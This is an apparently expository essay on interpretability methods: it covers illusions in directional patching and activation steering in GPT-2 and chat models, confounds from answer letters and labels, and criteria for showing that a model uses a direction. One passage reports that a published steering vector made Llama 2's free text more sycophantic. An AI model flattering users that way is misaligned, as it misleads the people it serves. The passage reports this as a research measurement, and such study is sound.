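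A weaker version of the argument still holds: output alone can't single out one vector, as the all-ones direction proves. For each behaviour, Braun's seven vectors also steered about equally well, but at most one of them can be exactly the direction the model uses.

### Patching through an inactive path

Directional patching may seem safer than adding a vector, because it uses values that the model itself produced. Makelov and colleagues show how it can mislead, starting with a tiny network. From an input x, the network computes three hidden numbers,

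h = (x, 0, x),

and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output ignores h₁. It would respond to h₂, but h₂ is always zero. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

Suppose we patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve h₃, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The projections differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced h₃. The projections differ because of h₁, and the patch copies part of that difference into h₂, where it affects the output.

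Activation addition is even more prone to this problem, because it doesn't need h₁. Adding 2 to h₂ also raises the output from 1 to 5, although h₂ plays no part in the network's normal operation.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. In their task, a sentence mentions two people, such as Mary and John, and then says John gave something to someone. The model should continue with the name that appeared only once, here Mary. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about which name came first. Later heads, called name movers, use it to copy the right name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 seemed to contribute little.

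They used DAS to look for one direction for name order in this feed-forward layer's 3,072 hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after the layer. Each patch came from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order. In the table, a reduction above 100% means the average preference reversed.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
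| Direction inside the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the layer's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the hidden activations in that layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching one direction inside the feed-forward layer nearly halved the model's preference, but patching all the hidden activations slightly strengthened it. The layer therefore doesn't normally carry the signal that the first patch seemed to reveal. It turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so changes in at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect its output by themselves. Yet most of the first patch's effect depended on the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger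 effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" reports a similar result for facts in GPT-2-XL. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found directions in feed-forward layers that changed the model's answer about one landmark to the answer for another, but the effect disappeared without the part of each direction that the layer's output weights ignore. The fact-editing method ROME is roughly equivalent to intervening on one such direction, which may explain why it works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

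Working directions in the residual stream, such as the ones for sentiment, are less likely to differ from the model's own representations, because the residual stream has no large subspace that all later layers ignore, and every earlier update at a token position passes through it.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so even a faithful direction will usually have an ignored part. Both sides accept that h₃ is the right direction in the tiny network. Removing its ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect, so the test would reject the right direction.

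This calculation uses a vector of length 0.45. According to the reply, the original code rescales such vectors to length one. Rescaling removes the loss, since patching along (0, 0.89, 0.45) raises the output to 5, contrary to the claim in the reply that it would make the loss larger. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output. In GPT-2's feed-forward layer, which has 768 outputs, removing the ignored part did make a large difference.

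Wu and colleagues also regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. In their own experiment, DAS flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer. They point out that the logit difference can halve without changing any behaviour, for example if a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But in this task GPT-2 typically gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one, and the patch would reduce that to about 6 times. A few components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

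The criticism of the GPT-2-XL experiment is stronger because each direction was computed from a single pair of facts and tested on that same pair. Each direction may therefore have captured only how to produce one particular answer.

Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later joined Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) as a co-author of a revised version of the original paper. Its abstract says that "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions can produce illusions. The two groups' disagreement is mostly about what to call the effect. Patching the whole feed-forward layer did not change the answer, which is good evidence that the unedited model does not use the direction inside that layer.

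### Answer letters instead of meanings

A vector can also work by changing something that only happens to accompany the concept in the test. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, using questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built contrastive activation addition vectors in four chat models with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors.

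Suppose a vector is meant to push answers from "taboo" toward "expected", and the letter for "expected" has been changed from C to A. A vector that represents the meaning should favour A, but one that represents the letter should still favour C. The table gives the average change in the log-probability difference between the two answers, after subtracting the effect of random vectors.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift toward the old letter | Shift toward the intended meaning |
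|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The old letter had the larger shift under every new assignment, but the vectors also had some effect on meaning. If the two effects add, averaging each column over all six assignments cancels the other effect. This gives about 3.6 for the letter and 1.0 for the meaning, which add up to almost exactly the original 4.63. Someone who tested only the original assignment would have attributed the whole shift to the meaning.

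Gao and colleagues found the directions to which the answer letters' logits were most sensitive. Each vector's component along those directions had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect. When they built the vectors from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the answer options, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale. The effect was also weaker halfway through the models than three quarters of the way through.

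The result varied by model and task. Qwen followed meanings more than letters in a larger test that also changed the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers. On a different set of questions, about social behaviour, the average effect across the four models followed meanings. The fixed letters also made this a severe test, because vectors built from a balanced mix of all six assignments should contain much less of the letter effect.

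A vector's effect on multiple-choice scores can also differ from its effect on free text. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for Llama 2 and found that the refusal vector greatly raised the multiple-choice score without making the model refuse more in free text. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score but made free text more sycophantic. This fits the mixed results that Panickssery and colleagues reported for sycophancy.

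### A label instead of better reasoning

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) examines a vector that seemed to correct a model's logical errors. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it, and it answered "entailment" almost every time. It therefore said correctly that "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice", but also said incorrectly that "Alice is married to Bob" implies "Alice is married to Alice".

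Researchers subtracted the average activation on problems the model got wrong from the average on problems it got right. When they added this vector at layer 13 only on contradiction problems, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. They then added it on 500 entailment problems, of which the model had originally solved 99.6%. Accuracy fell to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" on 298 problems.

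Several other results suggest the vector mainly changed the answer label. Adding a constant to the label's logit matched the vector's accuracy on the original problems and on three other reasoning tests. The vector worked fully when added only at the final answer, but not at all when added only while the model wrote out its reasoning. Even a vector built after shuffling the "right" and "wrong" labels among the problems changed every answer to "contradiction".

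Yuan and Vlachos say that the vector captures a preference for one label, but the unsteered model gave the same label to both groups of problems, which differed in problem type. By the formula, the vector should point toward entailment, so it is unclear why adding it produced contradictions. They also write that no strength fixes the contradictions without damaging entailment, but one of their tables shows perfect accuracy on the combined problems at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0. The collapse at the chosen strength of 1.5 shows that success on the target problems was misleading, but weaker steering may have worked better than they say.

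The same control would be useful for a sentiment vector in GPT-2. A researcher could add a constant to the logits of common positive words, equal to the vector's average effect on those logits. If the resulting texts match the steered ones in sentiment, fluency and relevance, the vector may do little more than make those words more likely.

### Evidence that the model uses a direction

The tiny network shows why no single behavioural test is enough. In the table below, "removing" means setting the component along the direction to zero, and the last row is for the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2.

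| Direction | Predicts the output on normal inputs | Removing it changes the output | Patching it changes the output | Adding to it changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Yes | No | No | No |
| h₂ | No | No | No | Yes |
| h₃ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| h₁ and h₂ combined | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The misleading direction passes all four tests. We can tell it apart from h₃ only by tracing the connections, which show that the input writes to h₁ and the output reads h₂, but nothing normally connects the two. A strong case that GPT-2 uses a direction should therefore combine four kinds of evidence.

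1. **Ablation harms the task.** Fixing the component at its average should make GPT-2 worse at the task, and by more than the same treatment of other directions along which activations vary as much. Patching the whole activation at that place should matter too. A lack of harm is harder to interpret, because other heads can sometimes take over.
2. **Natural variation predicts behaviour.** A higher projection in unedited text should go with a stronger response from the model. Among positive reviews alone, for example, it should predict how strongly GPT-2 prefers "great" to "terrible". Comparing positive with negative reviews would be too easy, because any readable direction separates them. This evidence can't stand alone: Wu and colleagues cite research on neurons in GPT-2-XL whose activity closely followed a concept but had little or no effect on tasks that involved it.
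3. **A traced circuit writes and reads the direction.** The residual-stream direction for name order is a good example. The heads in layers 7 and 8 write to it, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects where the name movers attend, far above chance. Removing the part that the name movers ignore barely weakened the patch.
4. **The effect survives changed wording.** The direction should stay fixed while the researcher changes the template, the answer words and any letters or labels. For sentiment, the scored words should be absent from the prompts that produced the direction, and free text should change in the same way as the logits.
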